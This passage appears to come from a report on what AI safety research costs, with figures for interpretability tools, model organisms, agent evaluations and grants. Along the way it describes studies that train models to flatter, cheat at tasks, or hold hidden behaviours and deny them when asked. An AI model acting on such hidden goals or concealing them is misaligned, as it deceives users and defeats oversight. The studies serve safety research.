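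bytes = tokens × numbers per token × 4 × locations

Gemma 2 2B computes 2,304 numbers per token at each location, meaning one point in one layer of the model. Each number takes four bytes at 32-bit precision, so 50 million tokens take up about 460 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) trained some of its autoencoders on that many tokens. In *Gemma Scope* (2024), Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google trained each autoencoder on 4 to 16 billion tokens, 80 to 320 times as many. For the larger Gemma 2 9B, 8 billion tokens take up about 110 terabytes per location.

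Researchers can avoid storing activations by regenerating them as needed. Lieberum and colleagues found that storing activations for 10 to 100 days usually cost at least ten times less than regenerating them once. They add that this depends on the infrastructure, and Google presumably pays much less for its own hard drives than a cloud customer. For a researcher who rents everything, regenerating may be cheaper. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, keeping 110 terabytes for ten days would cost about $730, while running 8 billion tokens through the model again would take about 80 H100-hours, or $220.

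### Studies that use ready-made tools

External researchers can skip most of this work by using autoencoders that someone else has already trained. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) used 26 free autoencoders from Google's Gemma Scope collection, one for each layer, to study Gemma 2 2B. The project took 250 GPU-hours on A40s, older Nvidia cards with 48 gigabytes of memory. That would cost about $240 at $0.97 an hour, the price of the newer L40S. The researchers had four A40s, which could have finished the work in under three days.

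Finding circuits, the groups of features that work together to produce an answer, took only about 10 of the 250 hours. The other 240 were spent on steering, in which the researchers changed clusters of features and measured the effect on the model's behaviour. Steering takes longer because the model has to run again for every change.

Projects on larger models can also need fairly little compute. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) trained adapters, small add-on networks, to help a model describe in words what its own activations represent. The models had 7 to 72 billion parameters. Training one adapter took four to six hours on a single A100 for the smallest models and 9 to 15 hours on three A100s for the largest.

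The team estimated the total at 180 to 220 A100-hours, or about $240 to $300 at $1.35 an hour. Writing the training labels with Claude Sonnet, a hosted model, cost about another $300, so a budget in GPU-hours alone would have left out about half the cost. The GPU estimate is partly an extrapolation, because the team measured the speed of an 8-billion-parameter model and assumed that larger models would be slower in proportion to their size.

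Free tools are now available for circuit research too. The tools introduced in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit-tracing tools* let researchers trace how features in Gemma 2 lead to a particular answer, using transcoders from the Gemma Scope project. A group studying a model without existing transcoders has to train its own.

### Training new autoencoders and transcoders

Training a single sparse autoencoder is fairly cheap. Lieberum and colleagues processed a batch of 4,096 tokens in 45 milliseconds when training an autoencoder with about 131,000 features on eight TPUv3s, Google's AI chips. At that speed, training on 8 billion tokens takes about 1.95 million batches, or 24 hours on the eight chips. An H100's peak speed is about eight times that of a TPUv3, so this is roughly 24 H100-hours, or $67. Generating the activations for Gemma 2 9B costs about three times as much, so it makes sense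 to train several autoencoders on the same activations.

Cross-layer transcoders, the method in *Circuit Tracing*, need much more compute. An ordinary transcoder imitates one layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and helps predict the output of that layer and every later one. This makes it easier to follow a chain of reasoning through the model, but each feature needs separate weights for every layer it helps predict.

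Ameisen and colleagues estimate the cost of one training run on each of two open-weight models. A run on Gemma 2 2B, with 2 million features and 1 billion tokens, would take about 210 H100-hours, or $575. A run on Gemma 2 9B, with 5 million features and 3 billion tokens, would take about 3,844 H100-hours, or $10,500.

A simple calculation roughly reproduces the smaller estimate. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, so each feature writes to about 13 of them on average. Two million features × 13 layers × 2,304 numbers gives about 60 billion weights, and the weights that read from the model add about 5 billion. At six operations per weight per token, a billion tokens take about 3.9 × 10^20 operations, close to the 3.8 × 10^20 that Ameisen and colleagues give. The transcoder would have about 25 times as many weights as the model it explains.

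Memory may therefore be a bigger problem than money. The standard training method keeps two extra numbers for every weight, so at 32-bit precision 65 billion weights take up nearly 800 gigabytes, about the memory of ten H100s. The typical academic in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey could use four GPUs, usually not H100s. By the same arithmetic, the transcoder for Gemma 2 9B needs about 60 H100s. A $10,500 grant would cover the GPU hours but would not help a researcher who couldn't get 60 connected GPUs for three days.

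These estimates also cover only a single successful run. If the whole project used 5 to 10 times as much compute as the final run, the transcoder for the smaller model would cost about $2,900 to $5,800 and the one for the larger model about $53,000 to $105,000.

### The Gemma Scope releases

The first Gemma Scope collection has more than 400 sparse autoencoders, or over 2,000 counting versions that differ in how many features are active at once. They cover every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and some layers of a 27-billion-parameter model. Lieberum and colleagues used over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. GPT-3's training took about 3.1 × 10^23 operations, so the collection took at least 35,000 H100-hours, equivalent to running four H100s for a year. That much compute would cost about $95,000 at October's price.

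A large grant could cover the $95,000 for chips, but the activations also filled about 20 pebibytes of disk. At the assumed cloud price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing them would cost about $450,000 a month, almost five times the cost of the chips. Lieberum and colleagues also had to read more than a gibibyte of data per second to keep data loading from slowing the training of a single autoencoder on Gemma 2 9B, so they built a system of shared servers. A university group would also need engineers to build a similar system.

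Google DeepMind (2025) announced its next, larger collection, Gemma Scope 2, in December 2025 for its Gemma 3 models. It reported storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters. At the same assumed price, that much storage would cost $2.2 million a month.

Even Google limited its most compute-intensive interpretability tools to small models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides single-layer autoencoders and transcoders for models of up to 27 billion parameters, but cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. In the standard method, the number of operations for a cross-layer transcoder grows with the square of the number of layers, so doubling the layers quadruples the compute.

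Google released the collections for free, so external researchers benefit from its spending. But Google's choice of models also influences what they can afford to study. A group that wanted the same tools for another company's open-weight model would have to spend closer to what Google spent than to the steering study's $240.

### The cost of finding every feature

For *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Anthropic researchers trained sparse autoencoders on one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models. They thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the model's features. They wrote that finding all of them, in every layer, would take "much more compute than the total compute needed to train the underlying models". People have since cited this as evidence that a lack of compute holds back safety research.

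The researchers presented this as a judgement and had no estimate of how many features there were. The judgement assumes that a model has a fixed set of features, which they doubted. It also assumes that researchers would have to search every layer and that the compute needed to find a feature would not fall much.

Figures from *Circuit Tracing* can be used to test the claim on a smaller model. Google trained Gemma 2 9B on about 8 trillion tokens, which at six operations per parameter per token took about 4.3 × 10^23 operations, or 240,000 H100-hours. The transcoder with 5 million features would take less than 2% of that. But Ameisen and colleagues increased the number of training tokens almost in proportion to the number of features, so compute grows almost with the square of the number of features. A transcoder with 50 million features could take up to 384,000 H100-hours, more than training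 the model itself. If the true number of features were 100 times larger still, the compute needed would be far beyond any safety budget.

The method now takes less compute. Ordinary training code does arithmetic for every feature, though only about a hundred are active for any one token. Code called sparse kernels skips the inactive ones. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that sparse kernels could cut the operations for a cross-layer transcoder by a factor of up to half the number of layers. For Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers, a 21-fold cut would reduce 384,000 H100-hours to about 18,000, or 8% of the compute used to train the model itself.

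Ameisen and colleagues had not tried sparse kernels and warned that using them might make communication between chips the limiting factor. McDougall and colleagues used a version of sparse kernels and found that the number of operations grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square. They also started their multi-layer networks from single-layer ones they had already trained, which shortened training further.

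The goal of finding every feature has also become less clear, because larger dictionaries tend to split general features into narrower ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no single feature that was active on all of them. Features seemed to become less general as the transcoder grew. If this continues, more compute would keep producing narrower features, and researchers could not tell when they had found them all.

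Small dictionaries miss things, however. On an 18-layer test model, the largest cross-layer transcoder matched the original model's next word in only about half of cases. When Ameisen and colleagues studied how a model refused a disguised request to write malware, the transcoder explained almost nothing that happened on the disguised words. A larger one might do better, so there is still a case for spending more.

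But more compute may not help if the method gives wrong answers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a test of a transcoder on an artificial model whose workings the researchers knew in advance. The transcoder matched the model's outputs but replaced a calculation of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts. A common training penalty that favors using few features encouraged this. The evidence from real language models is preliminary.

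The 2024 statement is therefore a poor basis for sizing grants. It was about a complete inventory of a commercial model's features, which external researchers couldn't attempt without the weights, and most studies need only the features relevant to one question. It may still turn out to be right about a complete inventory, but that depends heavily on which method researchers use and what they count as a feature.

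### Model organisms

Making a model organism usually takes much less compute than building interpretability tools because fine-tuning needs little data. Most researchers use LoRA, which trains a small adapter and leaves the original weights unchanged. The adapter's size depends on its rank, which can be as low as 1.

Much recent work studies emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on bad examples in one narrow area, such as dangerous medical advice, also behaves badly in unrelated areas. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced the effect in a model with only 0.5 billion parameters, where earlier work on open-weight models had used 32 billion. They also produced it with a single rank-1 adapter. At 16-bit precision, the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model take up 64 gigabytes and require a data-centre GPU, while the weights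 of a 0.5-billion-parameter model take up one gigabyte and fit on a laptop.

Mid-sized model organisms are also cheap to train. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that each one took 20 to 75 minutes on a single H100 or H200. The team combined three subjects, such as medicine and finance, with four kinds of task, and used three families of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Training one organism for each of the 12 combinations in every family, 36 in total, would take 12 to 45 GPU-hours, or about $33 to $123 at the H100 price. The team also paid for, or received as credits, many queries to Google's Gemini models, which wrote the training examples and scored the answers.

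One question in that study was whether the data a model sees in pre-training affects how far misalignment spreads later. Testing this directly would mean pre-training several language models on different data, which the team considered computationally infeasible, so they instead trained models from scratch on an artificial language with a vocabulary of 512 tokens. Pre-training even a billion-parameter model takes weeks on four A100s, so a model organism that needs pre-training takes roughly a thousand times as much compute as one that needs only fine-tuning.

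Some model organisms need very few training examples. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used about 20 examples to make models of 7 to 20 billion parameters sycophantic, meaning prone to flatter and agree with the user, and about 1,000 to teach models to cheat at their tasks. The researchers trained each of these organisms with five random seeds, but used only one seed for models of 70 billion parameters, citing compute constraints.

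The extra fine-tuning probably cost too little to explain the single seed. If each example had 500 tokens, teaching a 70-billion-parameter model to cheat would take 5 million tokens of training, or little more than one H100-hour. Four more seeds would cost less than $100 even if real training were several times slower. More likely, the team had trouble getting enough large GPUs at once or could not afford to repeat the later experiments on every organism.

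*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger set of organisms, made up of 56 versions of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The team trained each version either on 6,000 chat transcripts or on 40,000 invented documents describing the behaviour, then used one of two methods to train it not to admit the behaviour when asked. The team included researchers at Anthropic and on its fellowship programme, so they may have had more compute than most external groups.

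The dataset sizes allow a rough estimate of the training compute. If a document has 1,000 tokens and a transcript 2,000, and if training a model not to confess takes as long as training it on the transcripts, the 56 models would take about 325 H100-hours at half the chip's advertised speed. At a sixth of the advertised speed, which Khandelwal and colleagues found with default settings, they would take closer to 1,000. The training would cost $900 to $2,700, or roughly $16 to $48 per organism. These figures exclude failed attempts and the cost of generating the data with Claude.

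Sheshadri and colleagues used the organisms to test tools for finding hidden behaviour. An AI agent that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which used another model to write many varied prompts, raised this to 58%. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, though they raised the success rate for one behaviour from 1 in 16 attempts to 8 in 16. Researchers studying this kind of hidden behaviour may get more from using compute for extra queries than for training new autoencoders.

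Earlier expectations about model organisms were too high, at least about the size of model required. Turner, Soligo and colleagues reduced it from 32 billion parameters to 0.5 billion, so training on each token takes about 64 times fewer operations. Nobody seems to have published an earlier forecast in GPU-hours, so the error in compute is unknown. A researcher who had budgeted for a 32-billion-parameter model could have spent most of the money on something else. However, a 0.5-billion-parameter model may not misbehave in the same way as a frontier model, which is a reason to pay for larger ones in some projects.

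### Testing often costs more than training

Testing how a model organism behaves can take most of a project's compute. The fullest breakdown comes from *More Than Just Style* (2026), a paper outside safety research. The researchers fine-tuned language models to show different personalities, a process similar to making a model organism. Including pilots and failed runs, they used about 392 hours on GH200s, Nvidia chips that include an H100-class GPU, with 98 hours for training and 294 for evaluation. The total would be about $1,075 at the H100 price, though they ran the work on Isambard-AI, a British national supercomputer.

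The imbalance can be much greater when an experiment needs many answers per question. *Phantom Gains* (2026) tested whether models that train on their own answers really improve. It collected 128 answers to each of 1,163 problems at four stages of training, or about 600,000 answers for each version of the experiment. Training itself took only about 270 steps. The three main tests used Tinker, a service that hosts open-weight models and lets customers fine-tune them, and cost $1,465, mostly for generating 2.4 billion tokens. The small pilots that exposed four of the project's seven kinds of error cost $2 altogether.

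Researchers can estimate how long testing will take from how fast a model generates text. The adapter researchers measured 1,521 tokens a second for an 8-billion-parameter model on an A100. At that speed, generating a million answers of 200 tokens would take about 37 hours and cost $49. If speed falls in proportion to size, generating the same answers with a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 320 hours and cost $430, which could be more than the cost of making dozens of small organisms.

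AuditBench needed even more testing. The agent investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, or 11,648 times in all. It generated up to 25,000 tokens per investigation, or up to about 290 million in total, and the 70-billion-parameter models generated answers to its questions. Researchers could pay for the agent with API credits, but they would need GPUs to run the models under investigation.

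How researchers rent GPUs can affect a project's cost as much as how many hours they use. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026), a paper on protecting AI agents from attack, reports training 108 adapters on models of 3 to 8 billion parameters in 368.6 A100-hours. The paper prices this on an Amazon machine with eight A100s at $21.96 an hour. The total was $1,012 with eight jobs running at a time, but would have been $8,093 with one job at a time and seven GPUs idle. Renting single A100s at $1.35 an hour would have cost about $500.

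*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) gives a complete compute bill, which is rare for a small project. It compares ways of fine-tuning a model to recognise unsafe prompts. The team rented 109 hours on RTX 4090s for $88.60, including pilots, follow-up experiments, set-up and downloads. The main training runs took 45 of those hours, so the total was about 2.4 times the compute of the main runs. That is well below the 5 to 10 times that seems reasonable for projects using a known method, perhaps because the team had done its earliest pilots on a laptop.

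### Costs by type of project

Where researchers did not give a price, the costs in the table use October 2026 rates of $2.74 an hour for an H100 or GH200, $1.35 for an A100 and $0.97 for an A40. They exclude storage, and only the cost of the adapters that describe activations includes API credits.

| Project | Model size (parameters) | GPU-hours | Cost | Stated or computed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
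| Probe on 10,000 texts | 2 billion | Under 0.1 (H100) | Under $1 | Both computed |
| Circuit and steering study with ready-made autoencoders | 2 billion | 250 (A40) | $240 | Hours stated, cost computed |
| Adapters that describe activations | 7–72 billion | 180–220 (A100) | $540–$600, including $300 for API credits | Hours and API cost stated, GPU cost computed |
| One sparse autoencoder with 131,000 features, excluding activations | Gemma 2 (size not given) | 24 (H100) | $67 | Both computed |
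| One run of a cross-layer transcoder | 2 billion | 210 (H100) | $575 | Hours stated, cost computed |
| One run of a cross-layer transcoder | 9 billion | 3,844 (H100) | $10,500 | Hours stated, cost computed |
| First Gemma Scope collection | 2–27 billion | At least 35,000 (H100) | At least $95,000 | Both computed from the stated share of GPT-3's compute |
| One emergent-misalignment organism | 7–14 billion | 0.3–1.25 (H100 or H200) | $1–$3.50 | Time stated, cost computed |
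| 36 emergent-misalignment organisms | 7–14 billion | 12–45 (H100 or H200) | $33–$123 | Both computed |
| 56 organisms with hidden behaviours, training only | 70 billion | 325–1,000 (H100) | $900–$2,700 | Both computed, with assumed text lengths |
| 108 adapters for agent security | 3–8 billion | 369 (A100) | $1,012 | Both stated |
| Unsafe-prompt classifier, whole project | Fits on one 24-gigabyte GPU | 109 (RTX 4090) | $88.60 | Both stated |
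| Personality fine-tuning, whole project | About 8 billion | 392 (GH200) | $1,075 | Hours stated, cost computed |

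## Estimates for evaluation projects

Testing can take more compute than training in a model organism project, and it takes nearly all the compute in an evaluation project. Most evaluators query commercial models through an API, so they budget in tokens and dollars, using the earlier formula for hosted models. Older budgets have tended to be far too low, mainly because evaluators now test agents, which are models that take a series of actions such as running code or visiting web pages.

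### Why agents cost more than questions

In a question-and-answer test, the model reads a question once and writes one answer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol costs $2.00 per million input tokens and $10.00 per million output tokens, according to *PCF All The Way Down* (2026). If the question and answer are 500 tokens each, one answer costs $0.006, and 1,000 answers cost $6.

An agent is more expensive because it reads its whole transcript again before every action. Suppose it takes 50 steps and each step adds 2,000 tokens to the transcript, of which the model writes 500 and its tools return 1,500. The model reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and 100,000 at the last, or 2.55 million altogether:

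input tokens = tokens added per step × steps × (steps + 1) ÷ 2

At GPT-6 Sol's prices, the reading costs $5.10 and the writing $0.25, so one attempt costs $5.35, almost 900 times as much as one answer. A 100-step attempt would cost $20.70, nearly four times as much as a 50-step attempt.

Companies that host models reduce this cost with prompt caching. They store the part of a transcript the model has already processed and charge less to reread it. For GPT-6 Sol, storing new text costs $2.50 per million tokens and rereading it costs $0.20 per million. With caching, the 50-step attempt costs $0.99 and the 100-step attempt costs $2.98, so doubling the length of the run still triples the cost.

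A token count alone is a poor guide to cost. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the tokens that coding agents used with Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. On the low-effort setting, cached input made up 90% of the tokens but 27% of the cost. Output made up less than 4% of the tokens but 54% of the cost.

For agent studies, the formula for hosted models must also include the number of scaffolds. A scaffold is the software that lets a model act by giving it tools and controlling the input it receives at each step. A modest study with 100 tasks, five attempts per task, four models and two scaffolds needs 4,000 attempts in total.

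The choice of model affects cost even more. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) reports the cost of data-analysis agents at list prices on 6 October 2026. A task cost $8.46 with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model, about 150 times the $0.055 it cost with GLM, a model from Z.ai. Having several agents share the work multiplied the cost per task by 1.7 to 4, depending on the group of models.

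### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Princeton researchers, is the best public record of what agent evaluations cost. The team tested nine models on nine benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. They ran 21,730 rollouts, each a single attempt by an agent at one task. This cost about $40,000, or $1.84 per rollout. OpenAI covered part of the total with API credits.

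The cost of a single run, meaning one agent attempting every task in a benchmark, varies widely around the average. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) lists costs on the leaderboard in April 2026 ranging from $0.12 for the cheapest run on SciCode to $2,829 for the most expensive on GAIA.

The same article describes a second total, $46,000 for 242 runs, as an independent reproduction of the first. It is not one. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, added up the costs recorded on the leaderboard, which had grown since the original paper, and he was also a co-author of that paper. The two totals agree because they come from largely the same data. His breakdown by benchmark is more useful:

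| Benchmark | Tasks | Median cost per run | Highest cost per run | Median cost per task | Highest cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (fixing software bugs) | 50 | $163 | $1,600 | $3.26 | $32.00 |
| Online Mind2Web (using websites) | 300 | $276 | $1,610 | $0.92 | $5.37 |
| GAIA (questions that require web research) | 165 | $140 | $2,829 | $0.85 | $17.14 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research papers) | 45 | $66 | $510 | $1.47 | $11.33 |
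| SciCode (scientific programming) | 65 | $67 | $625 | $1.03 | $9.62 |
| USACO (competitive programming) | 307 | $56 | $276 | $0.18 | $0.90 |
| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | $22 | $180 | $0.44 | $3.61 |

Suppose a team plans to test one agent on SWE-bench Verified Mini, with five attempts at each of the 50 tasks. At the leaderboard's average of $1.84 per rollout, it would budget $460 for the 250 rollouts. The median agent would cost $815, or 1.8 times the budget. The most expensive agent would cost $8,000, so the budget would run out after 14 rollouts. On USACO, a budget based on the same average would be ten times what the median agent costs.

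A benchmark can also be expensive just because it has many tasks. Kapoor and colleagues found that Online Mind2Web had the highest average cost per run, at over $450, but it has 300 tasks, so each rollout cost only about $1.50, less than the overall average of $1.84. A budget based on that average would have covered a typical agent on this benchmark, but not Claude Opus 4.1, then one of Anthropic's most expensive models. The team decided not to test Opus 4.1 on it because they expected to pay about $20,000, half the cost of the entire project.

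Scaffolds are easier to economise on. On Online Mind2Web, one scaffold with GPT-5 cost $171 and another with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. Part of that gap comes from the models, but *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* also cites a $22,000 study of agent configurations that found a 33-fold difference in cost on identical tasks. Safety evaluators can't simply pick the cheapest scaffold, though, because a weak one may keep the model from doing something dangerous that it could do with a better one, making the model look safer than it is.

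### Why older budgets are too small

Old evaluation budgets are too small even though the price of AI has been falling quickly. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) studied the cost of running three benchmarks of science questions, mathematics and software engineering between April 2024 and November 2025. The cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. But the cost of running whichever model held the record rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because newer models are often larger and generate much more text before answering.

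Under these trends, a researcher who budgeted $10,000 for a project two years ago would now need only $100 to $400 to do the same work with a model as good as the one she had then. If she has to test the best model available, the work would cost $90,000 to $3.24 million, or 9 to 324 times her budget.

The upper figure deserves little weight because each trend for record-holding models is based on only five to seven models, the data cover less than two years, and an 18-fold annual rise is unlikely to have continued for long. Across all the models in the dataset, the average cost of running the software benchmark stayed roughly constant. However, Gundlach and colleagues left out newer benchmarks with long agent runs, where costs may have risen faster.

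*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower fall in prices. Zhu combined 21,024 list prices with benchmark scores and estimated that the price per token, at constant quality, fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026 (95% interval roughly 10% to 59%). Gundlach and colleagues followed the cheapest ways to reach a given score and counted the tokens each model used, while Zhu measured list prices per token across the market. His first version, from August 2026, also reported a result per completed task. He withdrew that result in November because his token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 and the data could not distinguish a rise from a fall.

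Zhu's quality-adjusted prices fell by 40% because new models were better than old ones at similar prices. The list prices of existing models fell by only about 7% a year, and the average price of the models on sale rose by about 7%. A company that wants a task done can save money by switching to a cheaper model that is just as good. An evaluator can't, because she is studying a particular model. She pays roughly the same per token as before, so her bill rises with the number of tokens she uses.

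The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular each gave agents far more tokens than usual on cyberattack tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models released since November 2025 could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual token budget. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At a constant price per token, a budget based on the older limits would be too small by a factor of 10 to 50, which is within the range implied by Gundlach and colleagues. Both organisations tested only cyber tasks, and AISI notes that results from METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI systems, suggest the pattern may not hold for all software engineering.

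### What safety evaluations have cost

Nonprofit and academic groups rarely publish what their safety evaluations cost, so the clearest figures come from AISI. Its cyber runs, with a limit of 50 million tokens, cost about $10 each on average and never more than $60. Irregular's runs cost from under $1 for easy challenges to nearly $100 for a few of the hardest. AISI notes that the expense comes mostly from the number of runs. One hundred tasks with ten attempts each would cost about $10,000 per model.

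AISI has also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* (Bowley, 2026) cites data from AISI's paper showing that the best run by Claude Opus 4.6 completed 22 steps in around ten hours, using 100 million tokens at a cost of about $80. Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, cost five times as much per token, so a run of the same length would cost $400 if it used tokens in the same proportions. AISI averaged ten runs for each model, which at these rates would cost about $800 for Opus 4.6 and $4,000 for Mythos Preview.

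METR has allowed much higher spending. In one 2026 experiment, it let six models each spend up to $10,000 per run trying to speed up a process that people had already heavily optimised, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*. One run by each model could have cost up to $60,000 in total for that single task.

METR is best known for estimating how long a task an agent can complete, measured by the time a person would need. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord objects that METR's charts don't show what the agents cost. Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, replies that costs have risen because the tasks are longer. It estimates that the best models complete tasks near the limit of their ability for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share has not grown.

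Redwood's 3% figure also gives a rough estimate of the cost of testing. At $150 an hour, the rate METR assumed for human work, it implies $4.50 per hour of human work, or about $72 per attempt at a task that would take a person 16 hours. This estimate is only accurate to within a factor of a few. By Bowley's account, the $80 run by Opus 4.6 did about six hours of human work, or $13 per hour. Redwood's argument is reassuring for a company that wants to replace labour with AI, but less so for an evaluator, because the cost of each attempt doubles if the tasks needed to challenge the newest model double in length.

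Some evaluations need GPUs as well as tokens. METR's RE-Bench, which tests whether agents can do AI research engineering, gives agents up to six H100s for eight hours on each of seven tasks. One attempt at all seven takes 56 to 336 H100-hours, or about $150 to $920 at October's price of $2.74. In OpenAI's PaperBench, an agent tries to replicate 20 published AI papers. Running it with OpenAI's o1 model costs about $9,500, including $400 per paper for the agent's tokens and $66 per paper for grading. Because many groups could not afford the full test, OpenAI also released a version that skips running the code and costs less than half as much.

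### Ways to spend less and what they lose

Prompt caching doesn't reduce statistical precision, since the model sees the same text either way. In the 50-step example, it cut the bill by more than four-fifths. Caching requires the scaffold to add new text at the end of the transcript and leave the beginning unchanged. Some budgets may overstate costs by ignoring caching, and Ndzomga notes that the $2,829 GAIA run was priced before any savings from it.

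Researchers can also reuse existing transcripts. Kapoor and colleagues published all their agents' logs, about 2.5 billion tokens, so others can search them for dangerous behaviour and pay only for the model that reads them. Reading the logs showed that some agents had used the wrong credit card when booking flights, and that one scaffold contained examples from the benchmark, which forced the team to discard results it had already paid for. Old transcripts don't show how a new model behaves, and adding new runs to an old sample can be risky. The hosting company Together AI once replaced its version of DeepSeek R1 with another under the same name, so runs from before and after the change used different models.

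Using fewer tasks saves money in proportion but makes the result less certain. If an agent succeeds on about half the tasks, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ number of tasks)

With 50 tasks, the margin is 14 percentage points either way, and with 200 it is 7. Halving the margin costs four times as much because it takes four times as many tasks. The two agents on Online Mind2Web that differed by two points each attempted the same 300 tasks once. If their runs are treated as independent samples, the margin on the difference is about 8 points, so the experiment does not show which agent was better.

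*Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded METR's test from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take a person at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. The estimates for recent models became much more precise, but the added long tasks are also the most expensive to run.

Choosing tasks carefully loses less information than choosing them at random. For ordinary question-and-answer tests, *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites 100- to 200-fold reductions that barely changed how models ranked. The reductions for agent benchmarks are much smaller. Ndzomga's method keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved, which removes 44% to 70% of a benchmark's tasks. Across his tests, the best rankings from reduced benchmarks had correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 with rankings from the full benchmarks. The reduced benchmarks were much worse at predicting agents'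 actual scores than their rankings, especially when an agent used an unfamiliar scaffold.

That is a serious drawback for safety research because evaluators often want to know whether a model can carry out an attack at all, or how often, while a company choosing between products needs only a ranking. The method also discards the tasks that almost no earlier agent could solve, which are the ones most likely to reveal a new dangerous ability. It works only after someone has paid to run many agents on the full benchmark.

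The most common way to save money is to make fewer attempts at each task. Kapoor and colleagues ran most of their evaluations only once because some cost thousands of dollars per model, and eight attempts at everything would have cost about $320,000. A single attempt per task is often sensible for estimating an average score. If an agent solves half the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, going from one attempt to eight at each of 50 tasks would reduce the margin of error only from 14 points to 11. One attempt at each of 400 different tasks would cost the same as the eight attempts and reduce it to 5.

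Repeated attempts matter more when the question is how reliable an agent is, or whether it ever does something harmful. On one customer-service benchmark, an agent's success rate fell from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when it had to succeed eight times in a row. Rare behaviour is harder still to measure. If a model never misbehaves in *n* attempts, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence. An evaluator therefore needs about 300 clean attempts to rule out a rate of 1%. The cost depends on the length of the task:

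| Type of attempt | Cost of one attempt | Cost of 300 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service task (TAU-bench Airline), median agent | $0.44 | $130 |
| Average rollout on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard | $1.84 | $550 |
| Data-analysis task with GPT-6 Astra | $8.46 | $2,500 |
| AISI cyber task, up to 50 million tokens | About $10 | $3,000 |
| AISI network attack with Claude Opus 4.6, 100 million tokens | About $80 | $24,000 |
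| Replicating one paper (PaperBench) with o1, excluding GPUs | $466 | $140,000 |

The last way to save money is to stop each attempt sooner. AISI uses a limit of 2.5 million tokens when it estimates how long a task models can handle, partly so it can compare models under the same conditions. It allows 40 times as many in the network attack, 100 million, and thinks performance would keep improving beyond that. Short limits make the measured success rate too low, and extra attempts at the same limit don't correct this. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, enough to change a judgement about its risk. On AISI's cyber tasks, each doubling of the token limit added about the same number of percentage points. If the example followed the same pattern, each doubling would add about five.

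Irregular suggests choosing the limit by cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. This cost is high when the limit is too low for the agent to finish, falls as the limit rises, and rises again when most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already failed. The limit with the lowest cost per success is reasonable for measuring what an attack would cost, but it may be too low to show the most a model can do.

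Evaluators with a fixed budget have to choose between longer attempts and more of them. For three of the older models in its network test, AISI ran 15 attempts of up to 10 million tokens but only five of up to 100 million. Five failures out of five would be consistent with a success rate of up to 45%. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of its ten attempts, so its true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Cutting that range roughly in half would take about 40 attempts, which would cost $16,000 at $400 each.

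## How funders size grants and cluster allocations

Funders usually set researchers' compute budgets, often before anyone has run an experiment. Fellowship programmes tend to offer a fixed sum per person, while grant programmes fund whatever an applicant can justify. Governments award blocks of GPU-hours on public machines, and some philanthropists pay for a cluster that many researchers share.

### A sum for each person

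Anthropic runs a fellowship in which outside researchers work full-time on safety projects, with its staff as mentors. For the first cohort, due to start in March 2025, Anthropic budgeted about $10,000 per fellow per month for six months to cover compute, human data and other research costs. For the January 2027 cohort, it offers about $15,000 per fellow per month for compute over four months. Both budgets total about $60,000 per fellow.

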